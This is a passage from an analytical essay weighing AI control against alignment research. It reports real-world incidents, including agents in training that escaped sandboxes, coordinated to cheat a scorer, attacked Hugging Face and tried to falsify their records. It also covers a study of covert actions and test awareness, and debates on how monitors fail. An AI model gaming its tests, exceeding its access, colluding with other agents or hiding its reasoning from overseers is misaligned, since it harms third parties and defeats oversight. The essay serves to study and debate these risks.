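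OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that keeping reasoning open to monitoring was a central goal of the company's research. He and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the looped design to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder even without such design changes, but he thought researchers could strengthen it.

Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the example it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications. The length of the control window may therefore depend partly on whether companies can agree to give up some efficiency, which control researchers can't decide for them.

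Losing readable reasoning would also hurt alignment work, because researchers use a model's written reasoning to find out why it misbehaved and to judge whether it was only pretending to behave well. The loss wouldn't make an aligned model misaligned, but it would disable any safeguard that relied on reading the reasoning. People would also have less evidence that a model was aligned, which matters a great deal if they are about to trust it with important decisions.

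If AI models stopped reasoning in text that people can read, some control research would remain more useful than the rest. A monitor that reads written reasoning might become useless, but a red team could still test whatever safeguards replaced it. Researchers could prepare by practising control evaluations now on models whose reasoning they can't read.

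## What do AI agents' misbehaviour and the companies' responses show?

Much of the disagreement so far concerns AI that nobody has built yet. But by the end of 2026, people knew enough about how AI agents behave inside AI companies to check some of the arguments. One of these is about whether early AI will scheme. Redwood Research takes the possibility seriously, while Wentworth and Harris think it unlikely.

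### Looking for schemers

By May 2026, OpenAI had reported that it was using its own models to monitor its internal coding agents, including their written reasoning. According to *ControlConf 2026*, the company hadn't observed any scheming but was finding other kinds of misbehaviour. IT Brief UK reports that the system monitored tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. No real conversation triggered the highest alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered a moderate alert, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system.

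The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is reassuring about misbehaviour that people notice, but a schemer would look for actions that neither would notice.

The lack of serious alerts is therefore stronger evidence against scheming if the monitor was likely to catch a real schemer. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20 percent to begin with, as in the earlier worked example. If the monitor had a 90 percent chance of catching a schemer within five months, finding nothing would lower the chance of scheming to about 2 percent. If it had only a 20 percent chance, finding nothing would lower it to about 17 percent. OpenAI could estimate the monitor's chance of success with a control evaluation. A company may therefore need to know what its models can hide before it can learn much about their aims from watching them.

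In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, published a study of whether training could reduce scheming. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a stand-in for scheming. They taught models to reason about written rules against such actions before acting, then tested them in situations unlike those used in training. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, models acted covertly in at least 8.7 percent of test scenarios before the training and in 0.3 to 0.4 percent afterwards.

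That looks like at least a twentyfold improvement. But the models often recognized that they were being tested, and they acted covertly less often when they did. The researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a model never acts covertly when it recognizes a test. The rate that researchers measure is then

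measured rate = share of tests not recognized × rate of covert action in those tests

If the model acts covertly in 10 percent of the tests it doesn't recognize and in none of those it does, and it recognizes 10 percent of tests before training, researchers will measure a rate of 9 percent. If training teaches it to recognize 96 percent of tests but doesn't otherwise change its behaviour, the measured rate falls to 0.4 percent. This is an extreme case, and the training probably did improve the models' behaviour somewhat, but researchers can't tell from the score alone how much. OpenAI has since recommended that developers track how often models recognize tests and set limits that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

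According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly acted against the intentions of their developers or users. According to BestHub's summary of the report, *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that by February or March 2026 agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It would probably have failed if people had actively investigated it or tried to shut it down. METR apparently found no sign that the agents wanted power in the long term.

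### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, though the activity that led to it had begun in May.

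METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour using about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and helped each other cheat on their tasks. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had quickly found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they mistakenly believed the automatic scorer would fail them if it detected how they did it. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted the solutions to particular tasks, or access that other agents could use too.

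The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigators inferred all this partly from the agents' written reasoning, which is good evidence only as long as agents don't disguise it. These agents were already willing to fake evidence for a scorer. If later agents learned to fake their reasoning for human investigators, nobody could work out their motives this way.

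Alignment and control both failed. OpenAI's training had produced agents that would attack another company to improve their scores, and neither its sandboxes nor its monitoring stopped them. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring especially on the internal use of its most capable models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test.

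METR and Redwood Research didn't assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so outsiders have to rely mostly on the company's own account. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

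The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI already knew what kind of attack the system had to catch. A fairer test came on 20 September, when a model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The sandbox had failed again, but this time OpenAI found out while training was still running. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

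### What each side can claim

Supporters of control can point out that OpenAI didn't need to understand the agents' motives to stop them. A working sandbox, or a timely alarm that someone acted on, would have prevented the attack whether the agents were scheming or just trying to get a better score. This supports Shlegeris's reply to Wentworth that control covers some dangers that don't involve scheming.

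A sceptic could answer that the incident shows the need for better computer security but has little bearing on control research. The sceptic has a point about July, since OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, a step that required no new theory. But ordinary security doesn't usually have to deal with hundreds of intruders who are already inside and working together at great speed. The September escape also came after OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its defences, so researchers still had something to learn about how well those defences would hold.

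People who favour alignment can point out that the agents broke rules in pursuit of a score, and that nobody found evidence of a long-term plan to gain power. If training taught the agents to value the score too much, better training might solve the problem for every later use of the model, including uses where people can't sandbox it. Chen and colleagues had already shown that AI agents could reduce measurable failures of this kind, though not eliminate them.

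However, the incident counts against Harris's expectation that AI will remain aligned throughout the control window, because these agents weren't aligned even though they were probably too weak to take over. It fits better with his other prediction, that reinforcement learning on long tasks would lead models to seek power as a means to an end. The agents sought access to Hugging Face to help with their tasks.

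The agents also resembled Alex Mallen's "fitness seekers", except that some ended their own attempts so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do that. Mallen says coordinated plots become a concern only later, but in July hundreds of agents coordinated without any long-term aim that the investigators could find.

The evidence therefore fits neither side's usual picture of early AI. It gives little support to the idea that current models are secretly waiting to take over, but it also undermines the assumption that models will be fairly harmless as long as they aren't scheming. After five months of monitoring and a close look at the agents' reasoning, someone who based the case for control entirely on scheming should be somewhat less confident, though someone who thought control would be of little use until AI began to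 scheme should revise their view more.

### What the companies plan to do

All three leading companies with published plans rely on more than one kind of work. Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan, for example, has the two lines of defence described earlier. The companies differ more in what they do when they find evidence of misalignment.

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, named after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter, describes a way to catch and correct misalignment. Developers train a model and audit it at several points with many different methods. If they see a warning sign, they look for its cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They repeat this until the warning signs stop, then keep monitoring the model after release. No single audit is reliable enough, but the essay argues that about half a dozen good ones should catch dangerous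 misalignment in AI roughly as capable as human experts.

The plan shares some safeguards with control, but a control researcher prepares for a model that is as misaligned as possible, while Anthropic would respond to evidence of how misaligned the model is and might add safeguards only where that evidence shows they are needed. The essay calls this a bet that alignment is likely to be tractable and necessary. It accepts that the approach largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety.

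Its main weakness is that a model can pass the audits because it is aligned or because it is good at passing audits. Suppose that an aligned model always passes, and that a misaligned one has a 5 percent chance of passing. If each attempt at training has a chance *m* of producing a misaligned model, then

P(misaligned, given that it passes) = 5% × *m* / (5% × *m* + 1 − *m*)

| Chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model | Average attempts before one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
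|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 6.9 | 31% |

The same audits give strong reassurance if alignment is fairly easy and very little if it is hard. A company that needed seven attempts should suspect that alignment is hard, as in the table's bottom row. The table assumes that a misaligned model's chance of passing stays the same from one attempt to the next, but changes that developers make in response to the audits might raise it. Anthropic thinks a company with excellent versions of all the audits might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three audits, a handful of repetitions could lead to failure.

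OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar cycle with a model for long tasks. The company gave some staff access to the model and saw new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. It withdrew access, built new tests from these failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and added monitoring that considers a whole sequence of actions. Then it restored limited access. The company needed monitoring to catch failures that alignment tests missed, and better alignment so that the model would cause fewer of them.

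OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, went further and argued that developers should have to document the safety of any leading reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express describes its three parts as alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training comes first and includes making sure that models don't earn rewards by cheating. The guidelines also keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.

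These guidelines apply only to training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company is less sure during training that a model is aligned, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. Once staff or customers use the model, it needs access to more systems to do its work, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and on limits built into those systems. The company says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and that the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

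This order is almost the reverse of what one might expect from the phrase "first line of defence". A company can tightly restrict a model during training with only a modest loss of usefulness. It can't do the same with a model that people want to use for open-ended work on the internet, so restricting a model because of doubts about its alignment sacrifices more usefulness as release approaches.

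OpenAI says it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November.

The delay shows that OpenAI was willing to hold back a model for safety reasons even with its new safeguards in place, but not whether the successor is better aligned. From outside, an aligned model looks much the same as one that has only learned to behave well in tests. Anthropic's plan has the same uncertainty.

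OpenAI's leaders have also begun to argue that alignment alone won't be enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, covers a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was capable of. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed each set threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on whether people can monitor the models, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor.

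### Would companies use better methods?

The opening talk at the 2026 control conference raised the hypothesis that AI companies' unwillingness to give up capability for safety, rather than a shortage of safety techniques, is holding the field back.

OpenAI's behaviour before July fits the hypothesis fairly well. It could have cut its test environments off from the internet and monitored them more closely, but did so only after the attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the expanded monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Stricter security also significantly delayed research. California's attorney general, who has since sued OpenAI, alleges that its culture put growth ahead of safety.

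OpenAI's behaviour after July fits less well. It paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September it again stopped work on its most capable models, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was therefore willing to accept some delay for the sake of safety, at least after a public failure. But a model still reached the internet in September, so OpenAI's techniques, or its skill in applying them, were also inadequate.

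Competition may explain some of the unwillingness. OpenAI says its pause put it at a disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. Altman and Brockman want common standards partly so that more careful companies don't fall behind. OpenAI's proposal would also change incentives inside companies. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers could each veto a training run, and the people in charge of the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

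If willingness is the main obstacle, researchers should judge a method partly by how likely companies are to use it:

expected reduction in risk = chance that companies use the method × reduction if they do

If companies have only a 25 percent chance of adopting a method that would remove four percentage points of risk, the method removes one point on average. A cheaper method that would remove two points, but has a 75 percent chance of adoption, removes more, at one and a half points on average.

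For control, this favours making safeguards cheaper and less disruptive, such as monitoring that needs less than 20 percent extra computing power. Alignment can have an advantage here, because a well-behaved model is also a better product and may need fewer restrictions. But customers mostly reward companies for avoiding visible misbehaviour, so a company has much less commercial reason to pay for research into whether a model that behaves well is scheming. Alignment can also be expensive. Anthropic warns that each failed audit may force developers to throw away much of a costly training run.

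Research could also make companies more willing to act. Managers have something definite to respond to when a control evaluation shows a model defeating the company's safeguards, or when an alignment audit finds that a model has a dangerous aim. Such results will be more convincing if outsiders can check them. At the conference, Tanya Verma, co-founder of Tinfoil, argued that companies' internal controls aren't enough, and proposed secure hardware that would let third parties audit a company's AI without seeing the work it was doing.

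By November 2026, OpenAI had agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether the company's models could covertly work against their developers and, if so, whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect this.

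## Could work on control make matters worse?

Wentworth and Harris think control research prevents too little of the danger. Other critics think it could add to the danger by hiding warnings from the public, speeding up AI development, or teaching AI to see people as enemies. Some also fear it would wrong the AI systems.

### Fewer warning shots

In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that control could prevent warning shots, which are harmful but survivable incidents that make people take AI risk more seriously. He calls this mostly a guess. He expects control to make little difference if alignment is going well, but if it is going badly, he thinks control may replace fairly large warning shots with small, ineffective ones and with complete takeovers.

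Kulveit's reason is that governments and other institutions already resist takeover by any single agent. In most cases where a company's safeguards would stop a misaligned AI, he thinks the rest of society would have stopped it anyway, and everyone would have seen it happen. The public might learn nothing from an attempt that fails inside a company. Publishing the details could threaten the company's survival, so he expects it to issue vague statements that its safety systems worked as designed. He compares this with aviation, where countries acted together only after accidents had killed people, even when the problems were already known.

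Kulveit also compares control to a dam that holds back one-year, five-year and ten-year floods but not a fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build near the river, so the fifty-year flood does more damage. He expects that fairly weak AIs would make visible mistakes without control, while the AIs that get past it would be cleverer and better at hiding.

Ryan Greenblatt took the concern seriously but doubted that control was harmful overall. He thought it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of misalignment was to avoid looking for it. He asked Kulveit for examples of incidents that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response, and that would carry little enough risk to be worth allowing. The clearest case Greenblatt could think of was a weak AI that escaped and caused obvious damage with almost no chance of taking over. He found that unlikely, because an AI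 seeking power would usually do better to stay hidden. If it secretly sabotaged research or started a rogue deployment, either people inside the company would catch it or nobody would.

Greenblatt also asked whether Kulveit wanted companies to publish the weights of highly capable AI, since that would cause even more visible havoc. Greenblatt thought publishing them would kill a great many people and make slowing down much harder. Another participant called it "naïvely evil" to let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit answered that he wasn't asking anyone to create warning shots deliberately, but the participant had objected that he seemed to oppose averting them.

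A simple model shows what the two sides need to be true. Suppose that the later risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. A public incident would lower it to 14 percent, provided that people survived the incident. An attempt that a company caught and reported blandly would lower it only to 18 percent. If the public incident has a chance *q* of turning into a catastrophe itself, allowing it gives a lower total risk only when

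*q* + (1 − *q*) × 14% < 18%

So *q* must be below about 4.7 percent. If the company published enough about the caught attempt to lower the later risk to 15 percent, *q* would have to be below about 1.2 percent. Better disclosure removes much of the advantage of letting incidents happen. The model leaves out the harm to the victims and assumes that people know *q*. Greenblatt has asked how anyone could know in advance whether they would get a frightening warning shot or a full takeover.

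### What followed the incidents of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face was close to the kind of incident Kulveit had in mind. Better safeguards would have prevented it, it harmed another company, and the agents were probably too weak to take over. Greenblatt had said in 2025 that he didn't expect public accidents until it was too late, and Kulveit was right on that point. But the agents weren't following an effective plan to gain power, so the attack provides little evidence of how visible such a plan would be.

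Evidence about earlier incidents also favours Kulveit. *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been happening at the company "for a while". Models had broken out of sandboxes before, and staff had tried to patch the holes. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* argues that the July attack came to light partly because Hugging Face went public, and that OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose its part. When a company stops an attempt internally, there is no outside victim to pressure it into disclosure.

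Once the attack was public, OpenAI described it in strong terms, calling it a "warning shot", as Infosecurity Magazine reported in August. According to Platformer, OpenAI had also volunteered the information used in METR and Redwood Research's investigation. Through that investigation, people who work on control helped to make the warning shot more informative. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This supports Greenblatt's view that looking for misbehaviour produces more evidence of it.

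A dramatic account can also serve a company's interests. An article in Lawfare argues that OpenAI's framing turned the breach into a demonstration of its product's power, though it doesn't suggest that OpenAI staged the breach. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, complains that commentators accepted the industry's story too readily. In his view, OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly. Someone who accepts his account might conclude that companies need better security and see no reason to worry about misalignment.

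OpenAI's training pauses are the reactions most clearly connected to the incidents, because the company gave its reasons. The September pause is the more useful test of Kulveit's argument. Kulveit had doubted that a company would take strong action, such as shutting down, after catching its own model. OpenAI's monitoring caught a model's escape within minutes, and the company still stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days. That was much less than a shutdown, but it shows that catching an attempt can lead a company to act.

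But OpenAI was already under pressure after July. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Without those public incidents, it might have dealt with the September escape quietly.

The effect on governments is harder to establish. In September the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), says enforcement pressure intensified after a series of breaches, most notably in July. However, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says only that the investigation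 began in the summer, and AP's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a newspaper's claim that it had been under way for months. The investigation may therefore have begun before the public knew about the attack.

The incidents were part of the FTC's investigation at least by the time it issued subpoenas. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards. Industry executives and employees have also called on governments to intervene. Engadget mentions these calls alongside the safety failures, but that doesn't show whether the July attack prompted any of them.

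On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and outside audits. The accord aims partly to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, which fits what had happened in July. But the president had already ordered a voluntary scheme for examining advanced models in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm sees the accord as a move towards lighter regulation. A few days before the signing, Trump had said that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

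The accord has since led to some commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to aim for a board committee review by the end of January. The July attack may have influenced these plans, but nobody has shown that it made government policy stricter than it would otherwise have been.

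Serious harm doesn't always produce much of a reaction either. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes attacks on nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, in which an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to automate about three-quarters of the work. The newsletter calls the case wildly under-reported. The case involved misuse rather than misalignment, but it is a reason to doubt that society would respond well to harms that control failed to prevent.

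Kulveit's argument counts most against using safeguards that stop small incidents but not large ones, particularly if companies keep quiet about what they catch. It counts much less against research on control evaluations, which can expose failures before an attack does. Kulveit himself exempts containment based on formal methods or theory, because he thinks it has a better chance of working on stronger AI. Greenblatt is sympathetic to researchers who avoid work on misuse or on harms smaller than a takeover because that work might prevent warning shots, though he thinks companies should still try to prevent such harms.

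### Speeding up the race

In the discussion of *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Wei Dai objects that better control makes AI more economically useful, which speeds up the race between companies and makes a pause harder to arrange. A company that can't trust an AI to work unsupervised may earn little from it, but good safeguards might make the same AI worth selling. Oliver Habryka has a similar worry about the commercial applications that people think of when they start working on control.

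Greenblatt doubts that the additional control research he wants would have much commercial value, though he accepts that some of it would. He guesses that if everyone who might work on control tried to make AI more capable instead, they might speed up progress by about 5 percent. Control research should speed it up far less. If it had a tenth of that effect, for example, five years of progress would take about nine days less. Someone who thinks control research substantially reduces risk could easily accept a speedup that small.

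He allows that the effect could be larger in one case, where AIs are obviously scheming. Companies might then find them unproductive to use, and control would make them usable again. It might also make companies feel safe enough to take more risks. But this could happen only if the AIs had failed to hide their scheming, and they would presumably have preferred to fool their developers' tests.

Companies might also use control as an excuse to build AI that their safeguards can't handle. Greenblatt expects that they would find another excuse without it, but he still sees the risk as a reason to work more on evaluation methods than on the safeguards themselves. If everyone can see when safeguards fail, people can more easily criticise a company that continues anyway.

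OpenAI's September pause gives Dai's objection some support. The company resumed training on 1 October, after strengthening its defences, so better safeguards helped it to continue building more capable models. Without them, it might have paused for longer, or it might have resumed under competitive pressure with weaker safeguards.

A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* raises a different form of the objection, pointing out that AI may speed up capabilities research as much as safety research. Suppose that at human speed, alignment would take another ten years and superintelligence another six. If controlled AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, superintelligence still arrives first, in about seven months, while alignment takes a year.

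Shlegeris replied that the situation would be even worse if AIs could deceive their users with impunity, escape or sabotage work. For example, if sabotage meant that alignment research went only twice as fast, it would take five years instead of one. Control could prevent that, but someone would still have to delay superintelligence by at least five months for alignment to be ready in time.

The commenter therefore wanted supporters of control to say clearly that their strategy included a pause. Shlegeris answered that they had never recommended control as the only plan. Redwood Research's 2024 post also advised companies not to build wildly superintelligent AI while weaker AI could solve the critical problems. It suggested that the public ask companies for both control and restraint, and that governments might eventually require effective control through regulation or international agreement.

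Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), makes a similar argument against alignment research. He accepts that work on alignment or control reduces some risks, but says it also makes superintelligence much easier to develop commercially. He thinks the main danger is the power superintelligence gives to whoever wields it, whether a person or an AI that has escaped human control. It might help someone discover a cheap technology capable of ending humanity. He argues that companies already have commercial reasons to pay for alignment, but that markets provide far too little of the work needed to stop dangerous technologies from spreading.

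Inchul Yum makes a related argument about alignment, which Yum thinks probably does more harm than good because it makes AI easier for malicious people to use. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini replies that people should compare the chance of a safe outcome with and without alignment work. Many of the harms Yum lists, such as more surveillance, could happen without that work. Yum also leaves out the catastrophes that alignment might prevent. An AI that refuses to obey anyone would be hard to misuse but could still be disastrous.

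This is a good response to the worry about misuse, but it only partly answers Nielsen's objection. Kirk-Giannini assumes for simplicity that AI research would continue at its normal rate without alignment work, but Nielsen thinks alignment work helps set that rate. To answer him, people would have to estimate how much each alignment or control project speeds up AI, as well as how much risk it removes.

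The acceleration objection therefore gives no general reason to prefer alignment. It counts most against projects that mainly make AI cheaper or easier to sell, and against companies that treat good safeguards as permission to build something more dangerous. The cheap, convenient safeguards that companies are most likely to use may also speed them up the most, which is a problem for anyone who wants companies to adopt control. A control evaluation that shows a model is too dangerous to use would slow them down.

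### Teaching AI to be an adversary

Control researchers deliberately treat AI as an opponent. They write about how it might attack, and red teams train models to play the attacker. Later models might learn that role from this work.

Work on control could make matters worse if, as Harris argues, a language model mostly simulates the kinds of characters in its training data. If a lot of that text portrays AIs as captives plotting against their guards, a model may learn to expect this of an AI and act accordingly.

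Kulveit describes a similar process in his exchange with Greenblatt, though he is discussing rogue AIs, not control research. He expects that a rogue AI's character could pass from one model to another if developers train the new model on the old one's responses. The discussion also cites a report that in 2025 there were still "relatives" of Sydney, a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious in 2023 for its strange behaviour.

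A model might also learn from how its developers treat it. If they assume the worst no matter how well it behaves, it may have less to gain from cooperating.

Control research may not make matters much worse. People have written stories for decades about AIs that turn on their makers, so a few hundred technical papers may add little. Developers can also keep red-team records out of their training data and give a model a different character in later training. Alignment researchers also write about scheming and build models with hidden flaws, so stopping control research wouldn't remove the problem. Banks audit honest employees without making them dishonest, and a model might likewise treat safeguards as routine if its developers presented them that way.

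To test the effect of the text, researchers could train two small models on the same data, but add many accounts of AIs fighting their overseers for one of them, and compare how the models behave. A clear difference would support the worry, though a larger model with more later training might respond differently. The effect of the relationship would be harder to test, because a model might say it accepted its safeguards only because it had learned that this was the right answer.

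One suggested remedy is for developers to be candid with the AI. They could tell it that they use safeguards because they can't yet verify its aims, explain what evidence would lead them to relax the restrictions, and relax them once they had that evidence. They wouldn't have to reveal how the safeguards work, and they could tell the AI that some tasks are tests without saying which ones.

But the AI would need a reason to believe them. A model that has been through thousands of staged situations might reasonably take a sincere message for another test. A company could reserve one channel that it never used for tests or deception, but breaking that rule even once might destroy the channel's value. Honesty also wouldn't win over a model already determined to gain power.

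Even if the worry proves correct, most control research could continue with a few changes. Researchers would need to be more careful about which records end up in training data and how often they deceive the models they test. A company using control would also need some way for a model to earn more trust.

### The possible wrong to the AI

The commenter on Wentworth's essay who asked for a pause also thought that control might be a "moral horror" if it meant building a vast system of surveillance and enslavement to get work out of misaligned AIs. The commenter would accept some moral horror to save the world, but doubted that control would save it. The moral objection applies only if the AIs have moral standing, meaning that how people treat them matters for their own sake. Nobody knows whether they do. Kirk-Giannini notes that philosophers have begun to ask how to keep people safe if it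 might be wrong to dominate, constrain or control AI systems in certain ways.

Shlegeris was very sympathetic to the concern, but he thought the control methods he was interested in were morally problematic only to the extent that it is bad to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. An AI that only wants to write good software loses little if people check its programs or deny it access to systems it doesn't need. The same restrictions take more away from an AI that wants to seize power, but few people would say a human with that ambition had a right to fulfil it.

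Redwood Research compares control to a company's precautions against its own employees. This comparison answers the charge of surveillance better than the charge of enslavement, because an employee who dislikes the precautions can resign. If an AI has moral standing and doesn't want to work, making it work might be wrong even if the safeguards are harmless.

A supporter of control agreed in the same discussion that it would be bad if AIs didn't want to work even for the payment people could offer, but thought control wouldn't make the situation notably worse. However, control would weaken the AI's bargaining position, which could matter a great deal to the AI. A worker who can't leave or resist has to accept whatever the employer offers, so fair treatment would depend almost entirely on the company's goodwill.

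Tyler Tracy accepted that the charge of enslavement was difficult. He favoured paying AIs for their work and giving them massive rewards once people had solved the main safety problems. Payment would make the arrangement fairer, but an AI that couldn't refuse the work still wouldn't have freely agreed to it.

Some control methods may also do more than frustrate a model's desire for power. Withholding a password is a mild restriction, but training a model to be malicious so that a red team can use it, or repeatedly putting it in threatening situations, might be much worse for a model that could suffer. Researchers who take this possibility seriously could use such methods less often, or prefer tests that don't need them.

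Alignment also raises a moral question. Developers who make an AI that wants to do its work don't have to force it. But they have chosen its desires to suit themselves, which some people might consider a deeper interference than restricting what it can do. Someone who sees nothing wrong with choosing an AI's desires in this way has a moral reason to prefer alignment where it is possible.

The case against using control is strongest when a company runs huge numbers of AIs that would refuse to work if they could. Research involves far fewer AIs, and some research could help people find out what AIs want and whether they would accept an offer. If an AI would reject every offer people could make, a company that believed the AI had moral standing would have a strong reason to stop using it, however good the safeguards were.

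## Under what conditions does each deserve more effort?

How much effort control and alignment each deserve depends on where the danger lies and on how much another year of work would reduce it. A simple model helps to keep these apart. Suppose that humanity has to survive the arrival of early transformatively useful AI, and then the arrival of superintelligence. If s₁ is the chance of surviving the early stage, and s₂ is the chance of surviving the later stage after getting through the early one, then

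chance of surviving both = s₁ × s₂

If an early AI secretly sabotages research that people will need later, that is a failure at the early stage in this model.

### An example with invented numbers

A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* tried out some figures to test Wentworth's argument that most of the danger comes from superintelligence. The early risk is 10 percent, which is within the range of 2 to 20 percent that Wentworth called sensible. The later risk is 99 percent. A billion dollars spent on control reduces the early risk to 5 percent, and the same amount spent on alignment reduces the later risk to 98 percent. The chance of surviving both stages is then

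- with neither: 90% × 1% = 0.9%
- with control: 95% × 1% = 0.95%
- with alignment: 90% × 2% = 1.8%

The commenter concluded that both kinds of work deserve billions of dollars. That seems right if the money is available, since even control's 0.05 percentage points are a one in 2,000 chance of saving humanity. But alignment adds 18 times as much, so someone with only one billion to spend should spend it on alignment.

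The commenter treats these two reductions in risk as equally hard to achieve, even though control halves one risk and alignment only slightly lowers the other, reasoning that each billion roughly doubles the odds of surviving a stage (the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure). The early odds go from 9:1 to about 18:1, and the later odds from 1:99 to about 2:99.

### The general result

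Call the amount of work that doubles the odds at one stage a unit. If the chance of surviving that stage is s, the odds are s / (1 − s). After one unit of work, the new chance s′ satisfies

s′ / (1 − s′) = 2s / (1 − s)

which gives

s′ = 2s / (1 + s)

The unit therefore multiplies the chance of surviving both stages by

s′ / s = 2 / (1 + s)

This factor is close to 2 when survival is very unlikely and close to 1 when it is almost certain. A unit of work therefore achieves more at whichever stage people are less likely to survive.

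| Early risk | Later risk | Survival with neither | Survival with one unit of control | Survival with one unit of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 63% | 66.3% | 74.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 64% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| 30% | 10% | 63% | 74.1% | 66.3% |

With an early risk of 10 percent and a later risk of 30 percent, even perfect control would raise survival only to 70 percent, less than one unit of alignment achieves. If every further unit doubled the odds again, people should spend the first two units on alignment. With a later risk of 99 percent, they should spend the first ten on alignment.

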